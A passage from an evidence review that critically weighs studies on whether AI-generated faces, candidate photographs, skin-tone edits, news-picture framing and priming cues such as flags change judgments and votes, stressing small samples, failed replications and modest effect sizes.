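The experiment doesn't establish that contrast caused the drop. If it did, the drop should probably be larger straight after an AI face, or after more of them. Alvero and colleagues checked for both and found neither, though the checks were imprecise. Raters may instead have spotted the fakes and become suspicious of everyone. In a separate test, people correctly labelled these eight faces as AI 79% of the time. But suspicious raters should have marked the AI faces down too, and the raters in the experiment judged those faces slightly more trustworthy. The AI set also had a different ethnic mix, with two Indian and two Brazilian faces where the real set had two White and two East Asian ones.

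The null result for retouching is weak evidence that ordinary photo editing is harmless. In the calibration photographs, software scored the retouched faces only 0.127 points more attractive on a five-point scale. People rated the AI faces 2.76 points more attractive than the real ones on a seven-point scale. A heavier edit might have had the same effect as the AI faces.

The researchers preregistered the experiment, but the results for hireability (p = 0.042) and interviews (p = 0.037) only just reached significance. The result for trustworthiness was stronger (p = 0.007). The drop in hireability could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.29 points. If the true drop were half the reported one, a study this precise would have found a significant result only about 17% of the time. The agreement among the three outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated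 the same faces on all of them.

Ordinary AI pictures should also have less effect than the ones in the experiment. GPT Image 2's faces scored 1.81 points higher than photographs and those of Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.37 higher, compared with 2.76 for the experiment's faces. If the drop in hireability shrinks in proportion, it would be about 0.10 points after people see GPT Image 2's faces and 0.02 after they see Nano Banana Pro's. The experiment took place in one sitting, so it can't show whether people's standards return to normal by the next day.

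### A voter's own face

Voters should be harder to sway than these recruiters, because they know a politician's party and have often seen years of news coverage. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) tested whether people prefer politicians who look like them by blending each participant's photograph into a candidate's face, subtly enough that participants didn't notice. Across three studies with more than 1,000 US voters, people leaned towards the candidate who shared some of their features.

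Whether people were swayed depended on what they already knew. In the study of George Bush and John Kerry, the blend swayed weak partisans and independents but not strong partisans. The third study used both famous and obscure possible candidates for 2008. Agreement on party and policy mattered more than the face, which had an effect mainly when the candidate was obscure. In Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?*, a political scientist concludes that the findings also show important limits on the influence of a candidate's appearance.

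### Lighter and darker pictures of Barack Obama

During the 2008 primaries, critics accused Hillary Clinton's campaign of darkening footage of Barack Obama in an advertisement (Weaver 2012, *Electoral Consequences of Skin Color*). The darkening may have come from uploading the video to the web. But a campaign can also make a candidate look darker without editing, by choosing darker pictures.

Messing, Plaut and Jabon measured the brightness of Obama's face in still pictures from 2008 campaign advertisements in *Bias in the Flesh* (2017). Among John McCain's advertisements that linked Obama to crime, 86% contained at least one picture from the darkest quarter, compared with 30% of the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference was intentional, since makers of attack advertisements often use dark, shadowy pictures.

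*Do Explicit Racial Cues Influence Candidate Preference?* (Iyengar, Messing and colleagues, 2010) tested whether such pictures reduce support for a candidate, using 3,714 Democrats and independents in January 2008. Three groups saw photographs of Obama, Clinton and John Edwards beside one-sentence summaries of their positions on four issues, with Obama's photograph unaltered, lightened or darkened. A fourth group saw no photographs. Support for Obama was 4.6 points higher with the lightened photograph than with the darkened one. The lightened photograph also led people to tick fewer negative traits for him, but it made no difference to positive traits.

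With about 930 people per group, a 4.6-point gap has a margin of error of about the same size, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to nine points. The pattern is also odd. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the original face had a brightness of 0.68, the light version 0.72 and the dark version 0.53. Darkening the face changed its brightness more but made no detectable difference to support, while lightening it slightly accounted for nearly all of the gap. If skin tone affected votes in a simple way, the dark version should have had the larger effect.

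Iyengar and colleagues repeated the test in late October, with about 1,100 people and pictures of Obama and McCain. The gap was one or two points and not significant. They conclude that skin tone matters while voters are still getting to know a candidate, and that by October voters had enough other information. That may well be right, but this comparison can't establish it. With about 275 people per group, the October margin of error was around eight points before any adjustment for party, so a gap as large as January's would probably not have been significant.

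In October, they did find that the picture's effect varied with people's scores on an implicit association test about race. Among people whose anti-Black scores were two standard deviations above average, predicted support for Obama was 18 points lower with the dark picture. Among those with equally strong scores in the other direction, it was higher by a similar margin, so the two shifts cancel out in the average. This finding should be treated with caution, because a sample of 1,100 is small for comparing subgroups and two direct survey measures of prejudice showed no such pattern.

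The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from a replication. Messing and colleagues originally showed 630 people a light or dark picture of Obama and asked them to complete word fragments such as "L A _ _", which could become "lazy" or "lamp". People who saw the dark picture gave 36% more stereotyped answers on an index of three words. A critic then argued that there were thousands of ways to analyse the data. *Replication of 'Bias in the Flesh'* repeated the experiment with 3,151 people and found an increase of 5%. While collecting the new data, Messing found that a location check had wrongly excluded about 240 people from the original experiment. Restoring them cut the original increase from 36% to 20%, and rebuilding the index by the original rule cut it to 8%, which was not significant.

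Pooling the old and new data gives d = 0.07, which could mean that a few more people in a hundred write "lazy". The replication was not preregistered, but Messing reported every version of the index, and all of them gave small positive estimates.

The dark picture had almost no effect on what people thought of Obama. In the new sample, the difference in warmth towards him was d = -0.03, and the differences for competence and trust were even smaller. None of these was distinguishable from zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average drop in warmth of more than about d = 0.1.

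Conservatives may be an exception. In the pooled data, conservatives who saw the dark picture felt about four points colder towards Obama on a 100-point scale (p = 0.039 for the difference from other participants). But those who saw the light picture gave him only about 29 out of 100, so few of them were potential Obama voters. People who already dislike a politician may also find an unflattering picture more accurate. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which people who preferred a lighter picture of Obama were more likely to intend to vote for him, even after the researchers accounted for their political beliefs.

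Changes in appearance could matter more for unknown politicians. Messing tried the experiment with Jesse White, a less famous Black politician, and found that 83% of participants identified him as Black in the dark picture but only 36% did so in the light one. Because the shade changed which race people thought he was, Messing didn't treat the results as a test of skin tone. Iyengar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in Kentucky, in which white voters gave an invented Black candidate less support when the researcher had darkened the candidate's skin. In Weaver's experiment, which also used invented candidates, voters preferred the lighter of two Black candidates, but when a Black candidate faced a white one, Democrats leaned towards the candidate with more African features and Republicans leaned away. Weaver created these candidates by blending different faces, which may have changed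 their attractiveness too.

### Expressions and unflattering photographs

An editor can make a politician look worse without altering a picture, by choosing one in which she is frowning. This is probably the most common way to skew a politician's portrayal, but the evidence about its effects is weaker. The famous example is the 1960 presidential debate, in which a confident John Kennedy faced a haggard Richard Nixon. According to In-Mind's *The Surprising Effect of Facial Appearance on Political Decision-Making*, television viewers overwhelmingly preferred Kennedy, but people weren't randomly assigned to watch, and viewers may have favoured him already. The article also cites 1988 research in which the warmth or happiness people felt at a candidate's expressions affected their attitudes towards the candidate.

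*Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks?* (Herrmann and Shikano, 2020) describes a 2005 study that found strong differences in how favourably photographs in seven newspapers in the American Midwest showed candidates for Congress and governor. The study does not show that these differences won votes. *The right look* (Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2017) describes more direct evidence from a 2007 experiment, in which alterations to photographs of real politicians' faces could predict who won and lost mock elections. Participants in a mock election have little to go on except the face, so the same alterations would probably have a smaller effect in a real election.

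Messing and colleagues also looked at reactions to unaltered photographs. In the 2008 American National Election Study, about 2,600 people saw pictures of Obama for a split second, each followed by a Chinese character that they rated as pleasant or unpleasant. People who dislike a picture tend to transfer the feeling to the character. Participants rated the character unpleasant roughly three to five percentage points more often after the darkest picture than after the lightest. Expression and lighting also varied between the pictures, so the researchers can't attribute the difference to skin tone. The cause hardly matters to an editor choosing among photographs. The measure captures a momentary reaction to one picture, so it is weak evidence of how someone will vote.

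### When viewers know the party

Most voters know which party a candidate belongs to, so the candidate's face has less influence on their vote. Lenz and Lawson (2011), in *Looking the Part*, tested this with the 2006 US elections for governor and senator. In an earlier study, 64 students had picked the more competent-looking candidate from pairs of unlabelled photographs, leaving out any race where they recognised a face. Lenz and Lawson combined these ratings with a survey of voting intentions that had roughly 10,000 respondents for each type of race.

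Looks mattered most for people who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. In races for governor, when an extra 10% of students thought a candidate looked more competent, support for that candidate among the least-informed quarter of voters was 3.2 points higher if they watched more television than average and 1.1 points higher if they watched less. In Senate races, the corresponding gains were 5.5 and 4.0 points. Among better-informed voters, television made no reliable difference in the races for governor.

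The pattern remained when Lenz and Lawson controlled for each voter's party, ideology and views on President Bush and the Iraq war, though the gain fell from 3.2 points to 2.2. At that rate, a candidate for governor with a 20-point advantage in looks, about one standard deviation, would gain 4.4 points among uninformed heavy viewers. If those viewers are an eighth of the electorate and no one else's vote changes, the candidate gains about half a point overall, which could decide a very close race.

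These are correlations, and good-looking candidates might be better candidates. Lenz and Lawson controlled for campaign spending, experience, education and incumbency, and the interaction with television remained. Herrmann and Shikano also object that television may give good-looking candidates more coverage, and more favorable coverage. Heavy viewers would then be responding to what they heard about the candidates as well as to their faces.

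An experiment avoids both problems. Just before real primary and general elections, Ahler and colleagues (2017), in *Face Value?*, randomly gave voters ballots with or without photographs of the candidates. The photographs increased support for the better-looking candidates. In general elections, they swayed voters who knew little about politics but not those who knew a lot. In primaries, where party can't help voters choose because all the candidates share a label, they swayed even knowledgeable voters and strong partisans. The results suggest that the effect of looks depends less on how sophisticated voters are than on whether they have a better basis for choosing.

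The same pattern appears in other countries. Herrmann and Shikano studied about 1,000 district candidates in Germany's 2009 election, where ballots showed candidates' parties but not their photographs. The most attractive candidates won 1.2 percentage points more of the vote than the least attractive, a smaller gap than earlier German studies had found. Looks were related to votes only for candidates whom people remembered seeing on posters, though some of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. In Ecuador's 2019 local elections, ballots were long and complicated and included a photograph of each candidate. *The effects of candidate appearance on electoral success* found that attractive candidates did better, especially in the most prominent part of the ballot.

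Lenz and Lawson cite an extreme case, a study of elections to urban development boards in which voters knew almost nothing about the candidates and the ballots carried photographs. The best-looking candidates had close to a 90% chance of winning, compared with about 10% for their less appealing rivals.

These election studies all compare different people's faces, which usually differ much more than a good and a bad photograph of one person. Skewed pictures have to keep their subject recognisable, and a well-known politician also appears in thousands of pictures that the person doing the skewing doesn't control. The German estimate of 1.2 points between the least and most attractive candidates is therefore a generous guess at how much flattering or unflattering pictures could help or hurt a candidate whose party is on the ballot. A candidate in a primary or a local race, whom most voters have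 seen only once or twice, has much less protection from skewed pictures.

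## Do pictures shift opinion on issues?

Much political news is about issues, and an editor illustrating it chooses between scenes instead of faces. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2019), in *Framing fast and slow*, used two photographs of the refugee crisis in Europe. One shows a young boy who has been pulled from a boat, and the other shows violent refugees crowding around a fence. A fact-checker couldn't object to either photograph, but the first is more likely to make viewers think about rescue and the second about border security.

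Visual framing means choosing or composing pictures to stress one reading of an issue. The emphasis can come from what the picture shows, its symbols (such as stereotypical clothing) or the camera angle. Viewers have to infer from a photograph who did what to whom and why, which a sentence can state outright, so the same picture can suggest different things to different people.

News outlets with different political leanings choose different pictures. Caprini (2023), in *Visual Bias*, used image-recognition software to describe the lead pictures of nearly 250,000 articles that 22 US outlets shared between December 2019 and December 2020. In coverage of the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, Republican-leaning outlets more often showed fire, vehicles and darkness, while Democratic-leaning outlets more often showed written signs and armed police. Across all topics,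 the pictures differed by party at least as much as the text did. Fire began to distinguish Republican-leaning outlets only after May 2020, so readers can't rely on a fixed list of visual cues to detect slant.

A single photograph sometimes seems to change a debate. In 2015 newspapers around the world printed a picture of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned in the Mediterranean. According to The Conversation's *Refugees in the media*, the public response to the crisis had been tepid until then, and afterwards donations surged and the EU changed its policy. The Migration Policy Institute's *Visual Portrayals of Migrants as Threats or Victims Are Reductive* describes the shift towards openness as temporary. But large numbers of people were also reaching Europe that year, so we can't tell how much of the change the photograph caused.

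### What the reviews of experiments found

Experiments avoid this problem by showing different people different versions of the same story. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, with 64,083 participants. On average, frames shifted attitudes by d = 0.41, enough to raise support for a policy from 50% to 66%. They shifted behaviour by only d = 0.11, or about four percentage points. When participants also saw a competing frame, as they would if shown both the boy and the fence, the effect was d = 0.18, or about seven percentage points.

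The 0.41 figure is mainly an estimate for text. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015) observe in *A Clearer Picture* that framing researchers had, with a few exceptions, studied the text of news stories. Changing the text can also add an argument or a fact, which is harder to do with a photograph. The estimate may be too high even for text. Effects from older studies often shrink by half when researchers repeat them, which would bring this one down to about 0.2, or eight points.

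Kiwon Seo (Athens Journal of Mass Media and Communications, 2020) combined 20 comparisons from 12 studies with about 2,500 participants. Each compared people who read a text with a picture to people who read a text without one. Adding the picture had an average effect of r = 0.055 (d = 0.11), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The margin of error runs from just below zero to about d = 0.27, so a modest effect remains possible.

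Photographs did slightly better (r = 0.077), while drawings had no effect. Positive images reached r = 0.185, but from only four comparisons, three of them advertisements or appeals. The fourth, a flattering picture of an obese woman in a news story, slightly reduced persuasion. Across the six comparisons that used news stories, the average was r = -0.015. Three of the nine subgroups Seo tested were significant, and the result for photographs (p = 0.038) is the weakest of the three and could easily be due to chance.

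The review also doesn't measure how much the choice of picture matters, which is the relevant question for skew, because Seo left out studies that compared one picture with another. If the picture of the boy makes readers more sympathetic to refugees and the picture of the fence makes them less so, the two effects could cancel out in an average, and adding a picture would appear to do nothing. The individual effects ranged widely, from r = -0.37 to r = 0.46, but those two extremes came from samples of 43 and 61 people.

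### Pictures with and without an article

In a 2015 experiment, Powell and colleagues compared two photographs of the war in the Central African Republic. They chose this war because it had received little coverage, so few participants would have seen pictures of it. One photograph showed victims, which stresses the obligation to intervene, and the other showed armed militants, which stresses the risk. Articles adapted from the BBC stressed the same two ideas, and a third article was neutral. The researchers randomly assigned 1,082 US adults to eleven versions, some with only a picture, some with only an article and some with both. Immediately afterwards, participants rated their support for military intervention from 1 to 7.

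Among people who saw only a picture, support averaged 4.43 for those shown the victims and 4.09 for those shown the militants (d = 0.26). Among people who read only an article, it averaged 4.66 for those given the obligation version and 4.57 for those given the risk version, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that pictures alone have stronger framing effects than text alone.

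That conclusion is shaky when the outcome is support for intervention. The picture result only just reached significance (p = 0.05), the text groups were about half the size of the picture groups, and the gap between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better for what people said they would do, such as donating or signing a petition, where pictures had a significantly larger effect than text.

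When an article came with the picture, the picture no longer had a detectable effect on support, and the sample of about 680 people makes an effect much above d = 0.2 unlikely. Support averaged 4.66 after the obligation article and 4.43 after the risk article (d = 0.22), whichever photograph accompanied it. The photograph did affect willingness to donate, which averaged 2.92 on a seven-point scale among people shown the victims and 2.60 among those shown the militants. Donating was one of four intentions measured, and the four combined showed no significant effect, but the donation result remains significant after correcting for picking the best of four.

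Powell and colleagues suggest that a striking picture draws readers into the article, whose text shapes their opinion. They cite a 2006 experiment about the Iraq war that fits this account. Pictures with only a caption slightly reduced support for the US presence in Iraq, compared with pictures beside a full article or an article alone.

Sympathy may explain the effect of pictures shown alone. People who saw pictures of the victims reported more sympathy, and people who felt more sympathy supported intervention more. But the researchers did not randomise sympathy, so the evidence that it increased support is only suggestive.

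In their 2019 paper, Powell and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same photographs and articles. All 1,340 participants, who were US adults, saw both a picture and an article. This time the pictures of victims raised support for intervention by about d = 0.12 (p = 0.048). Averaging this with the earlier null result gives an effect of about d = 0.07.

To imitate distracted reading, the researchers also had some participants listen to piano notes and click whenever the pitch rose. The articles' effect on opinion vanished among these participants. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the pictures did not become more influential.

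They then ran the experiment with 1,249 Dutch adults in August 2016, using the photographs of the boy and the fence. The picture had no detectable effect on whether people agreed that Syrian refugees are a burden on the country. A sample of this size would detect an effect of d = 0.16 four times out of five. The null result may be specific to this issue, since Dutch readers had probably seen many such pictures by then and most already had an opinion.

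Distracted readers were more likely to agree to donate after seeing the boy than after seeing the fence. No such difference appeared among people who read normally or who expected to debate the article afterwards.

The donation results seem to conflict with Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that frames affect attitudes more than behaviour, but the behaviour here was minor. Participants in the Netherlands had just received a 25-cent bonus and only had to say whether they would like to give to a charity. Someone can do that out of momentary sympathy without changing their view of asylum policy.

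### Partisan pictures above neutral text

In a preregistered experiment in July 2021, Caprini tested pictures typical of real news outlets. About 2,000 US residents, recruited to match the voting population, saw Facebook-style news previews with a headline, a summary and a lead picture. For each of five issues, everyone saw the same neutral text, but the picture was either neutral or typical of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning outlets. Participants gave their opinion before and after seeing the preview.

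On police funding, people who saw the Democratic-leaning picture wanted to cut the budget by 3.8 percentage points more than people who saw the Republican-leaning one. At current spending, that is about $4.5 billion a year. The gaps on the other issues were smaller:

| Issue | Question | Gap between the two partisan pictures | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police funding | Preferred change in budget, -100% to +100% | 3.8 points | 0.002 |
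| Iran nuclear deal | Chance that Biden revives it, 0 to 100 | 2.0 points | 0.025 |
| Inflation | Chance of a return to normal within a year, 0 to 100 | 2.4 points | 0.039 |
| Covid measures | Approval of health experts' handling, 0 to 100 | 2.3 points | 0.097 |
| Juneteenth holiday | Support, 0 to 100 | -0.3 points | 0.751 |

The standard errors imply that answers still varied by about 14 to 22 points after Caprini adjusted for earlier opinions and other characteristics. The gaps on the first four issues therefore have an estimated d of 0.10 to 0.19. They would be smaller relative to the full variation in opinion. For example, if the adjustments removed half the variance, the range would be 0.07 to 0.13.

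Two of the three significant results concern forecasts about Iran and inflation. A gloomy picture may make success seem less likely without changing what people want. Police funding is the only issue on which the pictures clearly affected a policy preference. Most of the shift came from the Republican-leaning pictures. Responses to the Democratic-leaning pictures never differed significantly from responses to the neutral ones.

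Caprini reports that the choice of picture changed opinion up to six times as much as the news preview as a whole. This comparison is misleading. Everyone saw a preview, so the experiment can't measure the previews' effect. Caprini's figure for it is the average distance between people's answers and the middle of the scale, which mostly reflects what they already thought.

The experiment also suggests that partisan pictures can widen political divisions. Democrats tended to respond more to Democratic-leaning pictures and Republicans to Republican-leaning ones. Most of the differences within each party were too imprecise to distinguish from chance, although Republicans clearly responded to the pictures about police funding. The evidence is stronger for Caprini's practical point that a checker who reads only the text would pass all of these previews as neutral, even though on some issues readers'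 answers moved in the direction of the picture.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had to look at the pictures. Powell and colleagues kept each article on the screen for at least 30 seconds and each lone picture for ten. Caprini excluded people who failed an attention check and discarded answers from anyone who spent less than five seconds on a preview. These exclusions and other losses removed about a fifth of the sample on each issue. Many people scroll past a news preview on a phone in less than five seconds, so the excluded participants may resemble ordinary readers more than the remaining ones do.

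Most experiments also show one side at a time. A person who follows the news for a month will see both the boy and the fence, and friends or politicians will tell her what to make of them. This could matter a lot, since Amsalem and Zoizner found that the effect with a competing frame was less than half the average effect on attitudes. Their experiments mostly tested text, but there is no obvious reason why competing frames would weaken the effect of pictures any less.

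Participants usually answer on the next screen, as they did in the experiments on occupations, and this also inflates the effects. Choosing an obscure war inflates them too, for the same reason that pictures of obscure trades moved answers more than pictures of familiar ones.

A rough calculation shows how the first two conditions combine. Powell and colleagues' second experiment on the Central African Republic, in which everyone saw the picture beside an article, found an effect of d = 0.12. If only half of the people whose feeds contain the picture look at it, the average effect across all of them is 0.06, or about two percentage points on an evenly divided question. If competing pictures reduce that by the same proportion as in Amsalem and Zoizner's review, about one point remains. That estimate covers only the effect on the same day.

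Experiments may also understate the influence of pictures. Most participants have already seen years of news photographs, so a study of refugee photographs measures only the effect of seeing one more. Comparing the groups can't reveal any effect of the earlier photographs, because it would be present in all of them.

### How subtle the pictures were

Few of these experiments tested anything as subtle as a generator that makes one neighbourhood look slightly shabbier than another. Powell and colleagues compared photographs of suffering civilians and armed men. They ran pilots to find photographs that clearly conveyed the obligation or the risk of intervening, then asked participants in the main experiment which of the two the material stressed. The answers differed strongly between the two pictures. A subtle skew would probably not produce such a difference, because most viewers would not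 notice that the picture had a message.

Smaller differences between pictures should usually produce smaller effects, so Powell and colleagues' d = 0.26 for pictures alone probably overestimates the effect of a subtle skew. But a subtle skew could have a larger effect than an obvious one if people resist a slant they notice and accept one they don't. None of these experiments compared an obvious slant with a hidden one, so they can't rule this out.

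Caprini's pictures are closer, because they resemble what readers of real outlets see every day, and each could pass as an ordinary illustration. But Caprini chose them for features that strongly distinguish the two sides' coverage. Participants also saw only one picture per issue.

A natural example of a subtle skew is the distance from which a photographer shoots a crowd. In *When the lens is too wide* (2021), Azevedo, De Beukelaer and colleagues note that during the Syrian refugee crisis most pictures in Western media showed refugees in large groups, with no identifiable individuals. They report that such pictures lead viewers to see refugees as less fully human, with political consequences. A wide shot of a crowded boat is accurate and looks like ordinary news photography, and few readers would ask why they never see individual faces.

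## What is left of priming research after the replications?

Priming is the effect of a brief cue on later thought or behaviour, usually without the person noticing the link. Several of the best-known findings have failed in larger studies, but the term covers several different effects, and some of them are solid. From the mid-1990s, researchers reported that stray words, banknotes and flags could change how fast people walked, how generously they shared money and how they voted. Those reports suggested that a slightly skewed set of images could also have a large effect.

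### Four effects with one name

Recognition priming has held up well. People who have just read "doctor" are quicker to confirm that "nurse" is an English word. According to *Priming of Social Distance*, hundreds of laboratories have replicated effects of this kind. Each participant completes many trials with related and unrelated words, so researchers can compare people with themselves, which removes much of the noise. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, cite an earlier review of 88 effects in which subliminal cues, which are too brief or faint to see consciously, helped people process related words, with an average of d = 0.80. But these experiments measure how quickly or accurately people answer a moment later, not whether their opinions change.

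Behavioural priming is the much bolder claim that an incidental cue changes what people do, and nearly all of the replication dispute is about it.

Media priming is a shift in the standards people use to judge leaders. If the news runs crime stories every night for a month, viewers may start to judge the mayor mainly on crime, even if their opinion of the mayor's record on it hasn't changed. Viewers know they are watching crime stories, so the effect doesn't depend on hidden cues, and the failed replications provide little evidence about it. Pictures of run-down streets might work this way, by leading people to judge a council mainly on decay.

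Racial priming is the idea that a campaign picture hinting at race may make viewers' existing racial attitudes count for more when they choose a candidate.

### The walking experiment

Behavioural priming became famous through three experiments that Bargh, Chen and Burrows published in 1996. In one, students unscrambled sentences, and an assistant with a stopwatch then timed them walking down the corridor. Those whose sentences had included words associated with old age walked more slowly. In another, participants reacted more aggressively to having to restart a task if a computer had flashed faces of Black men too briefly for them to see.

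Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with 120 students in Brussels, twice as many as in the two original runs combined. They timed the students with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and the experimenters didn't know which sentences each student had. Students with the old-age words covered the distance in 6.27 seconds and the others in 6.39 seconds. The difference is easily explained by chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the original result.

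They then tested whether the experimenters' expectations mattered. Ten new experimenters, who this time could tell which students had the old-age words, ran 50 students. The researchers had persuaded half of the experimenters that students with those words would walk slowly and the other half that they would walk fast. When experimenters expected slowness, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds with the old-age words and 6.52 without. When they expected speed, the sensors recorded no real difference, but the experimenters' stopwatches showed the primed students as 0.6 seconds faster.

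The effect sizes are rough because each group had about a dozen students. Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words and the experimenters' expectations both contribute. Whether or not the words have an effect, the result casts doubt on any older study in which the experimenter could tell what each participant had seen.

No researcher is in the room to give such signals in an online experiment, though participants may still guess what the researchers want. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, researchers told some of 749 US adults that a series of flashing images would make them feel warmer towards people who shared their politics, and told others that it would make them feel colder. They found no sign that participants changed their answers to match. This also eases the worry that participants in online experiments on pictures of workers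 gave the answer they thought was expected, although being told what flashing images will do is different from seeing an obvious row of male tailors.

### A flag in the corner of the screen

Among priming studies, those on flags come closest to a subtle skew, because a flag is ordinary in a picture and makes no claim about any candidate. Carter, Ferguson and Hassin (2011), in *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism*, surveyed about 200 people online during the 2008 presidential campaign. Half of them stated their voting intentions on a page with a small American flag in the top left corner, and this group's intentions moved towards John McCain. After the election, 73% of the flag group said they had voted for Obama, compared with 84% of the others. Eight months later, the flag group was less satisfied with Obama's performance.

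The finding attracted attention partly because most people did not expect to be influenced. National Geographic's *Seeing an American flag can shift voters towards Republicanism* reports that 90% of people believed a flag would not affect their vote. *Exposure to U.S. flag moves voters to the right* (Lowery, 2011), an announcement of the study, suggested that Democrats would be wise to remove flags from their stages.

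The samples were too small to support advice like that. Even with 90 people in each group, an 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points before any adjustment for earlier views. Only a third of the participants answered the final survey, leaving about 30 per group. That is enough to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.7, but not a much smaller one.

In earlier work from the same laboratories, *Subliminal exposure to national flags affects political thought and behavior* (Hassin, Ferguson and colleagues, 2007) reported that flashing people their own national flag, without their consciously seeing it, influenced their political attitudes, intentions and decisions, both in the laboratory and outside it. According to National Geographic, the flag moved people in Israel towards the political centre, including in how they voted.

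The large test came from the Many Labs project, reported by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) in *Investigating variation in replicability*. They tested the same 13 classic effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. For the flag effect, they used the 2011 paper's second experiment, which originally had 70 participants. People guessed the time of day in four photographs, two of which contained an American flag for half the participants, and then gave their views on issues such as abortion and gun control. The original effect was d = 0.50. Among 4,896 Americans in the replication, it was 0.03, with a 99% interval from -0.04 to 0.10. People who did the flag task first showed no effect either, so the other experiments hadn't masked it.

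Klein and colleagues also tested a faint picture of $100 bills behind a form, which had supposedly made people more supportive of the existing social system. The table shows these results alongside those of the walking experiment.

| Cue | Outcome | First report | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about old age | Walking speed | Slower (two runs, 60 people in total) | No difference (120 people) |
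| Flags in two of four photographs | Conservative views | d = 0.50 (70 people) | d = 0.03 (4,896 people) |
| Faint banknotes behind a form | Support for the social system | d = 0.80 | d = -0.02 (6,333 people) |

Badly run experiments probably don't explain the failure to replicate the flag-priming effect. Ten of the 13 effects in Many Labs did replicate, some at a larger size than in the original papers, and the flag pictures came from the original researchers. National Geographic has since warned above its article that the effect is very unlikely to be real.

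### The original team opens its files

The researchers behind the flag effect then searched their own records and found 33 flag experiments from 2006 to 2016 that they had never published (Carter, Pandey and colleagues, 2020, *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined*). They excluded two in which the groups had differed before seeing the flag, and combined the other 31 with their two published experiments, for a total of 9,656 participants. In most of the experiments the flag was in the corner of a survey, but in seven it was on a politician's lapel or in the background of their photograph, much as a campaign might use it.

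The average effect (d, corrected for small samples) was 0.04, with a margin of error from -0.01 to 0.09. The effect did not vary reliably with how the flag was shown. Carter and colleagues admit that wishful thinking probably influenced which two experiments they published, because they had looked harder for faults in the failed experiments than in the successful ones.

Carter and colleagues leave open the possibility that flag priming once had an effect. The 13 experiments from before 2011, most of them unpublished, average 0.14, which is distinguishable from zero (p = 0.011). A trend line through all 33 experiments starts at 0.20 in mid-2006 and falls by 0.027 a year. Carter and colleagues think the flag's meaning changed. After the attacks of September 2001 and years of a Republican presidency, Americans may have associated the flag with Republicans, and the association may have faded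 under Obama.

Many Labs can't refute this, because it collected its data around September 2013 and the trend line reaches zero around the end of that year, so both accounts predict its null result. The better objections concern the early experiments. Seven of the 13 had fewer than 100 participants, most took place on paper or in a laboratory, and the team had no fixed rule for when to stop collecting data. The later ones were mostly online and several times larger. When Carter and colleagues accounted for the switch to online studies, the decline was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.099). They also have no direct evidence that the flag's meaning changed, and they accept that the early results may have been false positives.

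Nobody can rerun the experiment in 2008, so this may never be settled. But even the early average is less than a third of the published 0.50. Pooling the team's 33 experiments with Many Labs gives about d = 0.03, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.07. That is about one percentage point in an evenly divided electorate, measured while the flag was on the page or shortly afterwards.

Carter and colleagues explained the claimed eight-month effect by proposing that the flag nudged people's stated voting intentions, that people then voted as they had said, and that having voted for McCain made them less pleased with Obama. They did not think the cue itself lingered in people's heads. This explanation is possible, but the long effect would then depend entirely on the short one, and a cue would have to arrive while someone was making up their mind.

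### Averages from hundreds of studies

Defenders of priming put more weight on the literature as a whole. In *From Primed Concepts to Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people came across words linked to an action or goal. The average effect on behaviour was d = 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the method. In their summary, *On Priming Action*, they describe this effect as only minimally biased by selective publication. Dai and colleagues also included pictures and broader cues such as money and God. They found an average effect of d = 0.37 across 862 effects from 351 studies, and they report that the effect remains after several corrections for publication bias.

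An effect of 0.37 on a vote would turn an even split into 64 to 36. It would be strange if campaigns had overlooked a cheap cue that powerful. Dai and colleagues' data give another reason for doubt, because smaller studies found larger effects, a sign of publication bias. One correction plots each effect against the study's sampling error and estimates what a study with no sampling error would have found. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a hostile critique, gives the result as d = 0.29. It also reports that only three of the 224 papers and reports in the analysis were preregistered, and that these average about 0.02, though three reports are too few to establish the true effect. An earlier review of money priming, which Dai and colleagues cite, also found effects in published and unpublished studies but not in preregistered ones.

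The correction to 0.29 removes only bias that makes the results of small studies differ from those of large ones. It can miss the effect of researchers trying several outcomes or exclusions and reporting the one that worked.

If priming did nothing and every study had 30 people per group, the significant results in the expected direction would average about d = 0.6. A literature in which three in five results were such flukes would average close to 0.37. Leaving failures unpublished could hardly produce that many flukes by itself, because only one study in forty would get a significant result in the expected direction by luck. Flexible analysis makes flukes far more common. Some of the effects are probably real, but we can't tell from the average which ones, or how large they are.

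The critique also objects that about 84% of the effects came from cues that people could see, whereas the disputed claim is that cues work outside awareness. This objection matters less here because viewers of a skewed set of pictures see every picture and miss only the skew, so studies of visible cues are the relevant ones.

### Can context explain the failures?

The effect of flag priming varied across the Many Labs samples no more than chance allows. It should have varied more if the priming worked only in some places. This counts against the usual reply to a failed replication, that the effect depends on conditions the new study didn't reproduce, though the reply is reasonable in principle because a flag doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. Klein and colleagues also asked about three things the original researchers had suggested might matter, such as how strongly participants identified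 with being American. None reliably changed the effect, although two of the five tests came close (p = 0.05 and 0.07).

Those tests can rule out large hidden differences but not small ones, because comparing an effect between two halves of a sample takes four times as many people as measuring an effect of the same size in everyone. With about 4,670 people, Many Labs could reliably detect a gap of roughly d = 0.16 between the more and less susceptible halves. Detecting a gap of d = 0.1 would take about 12,600 people.

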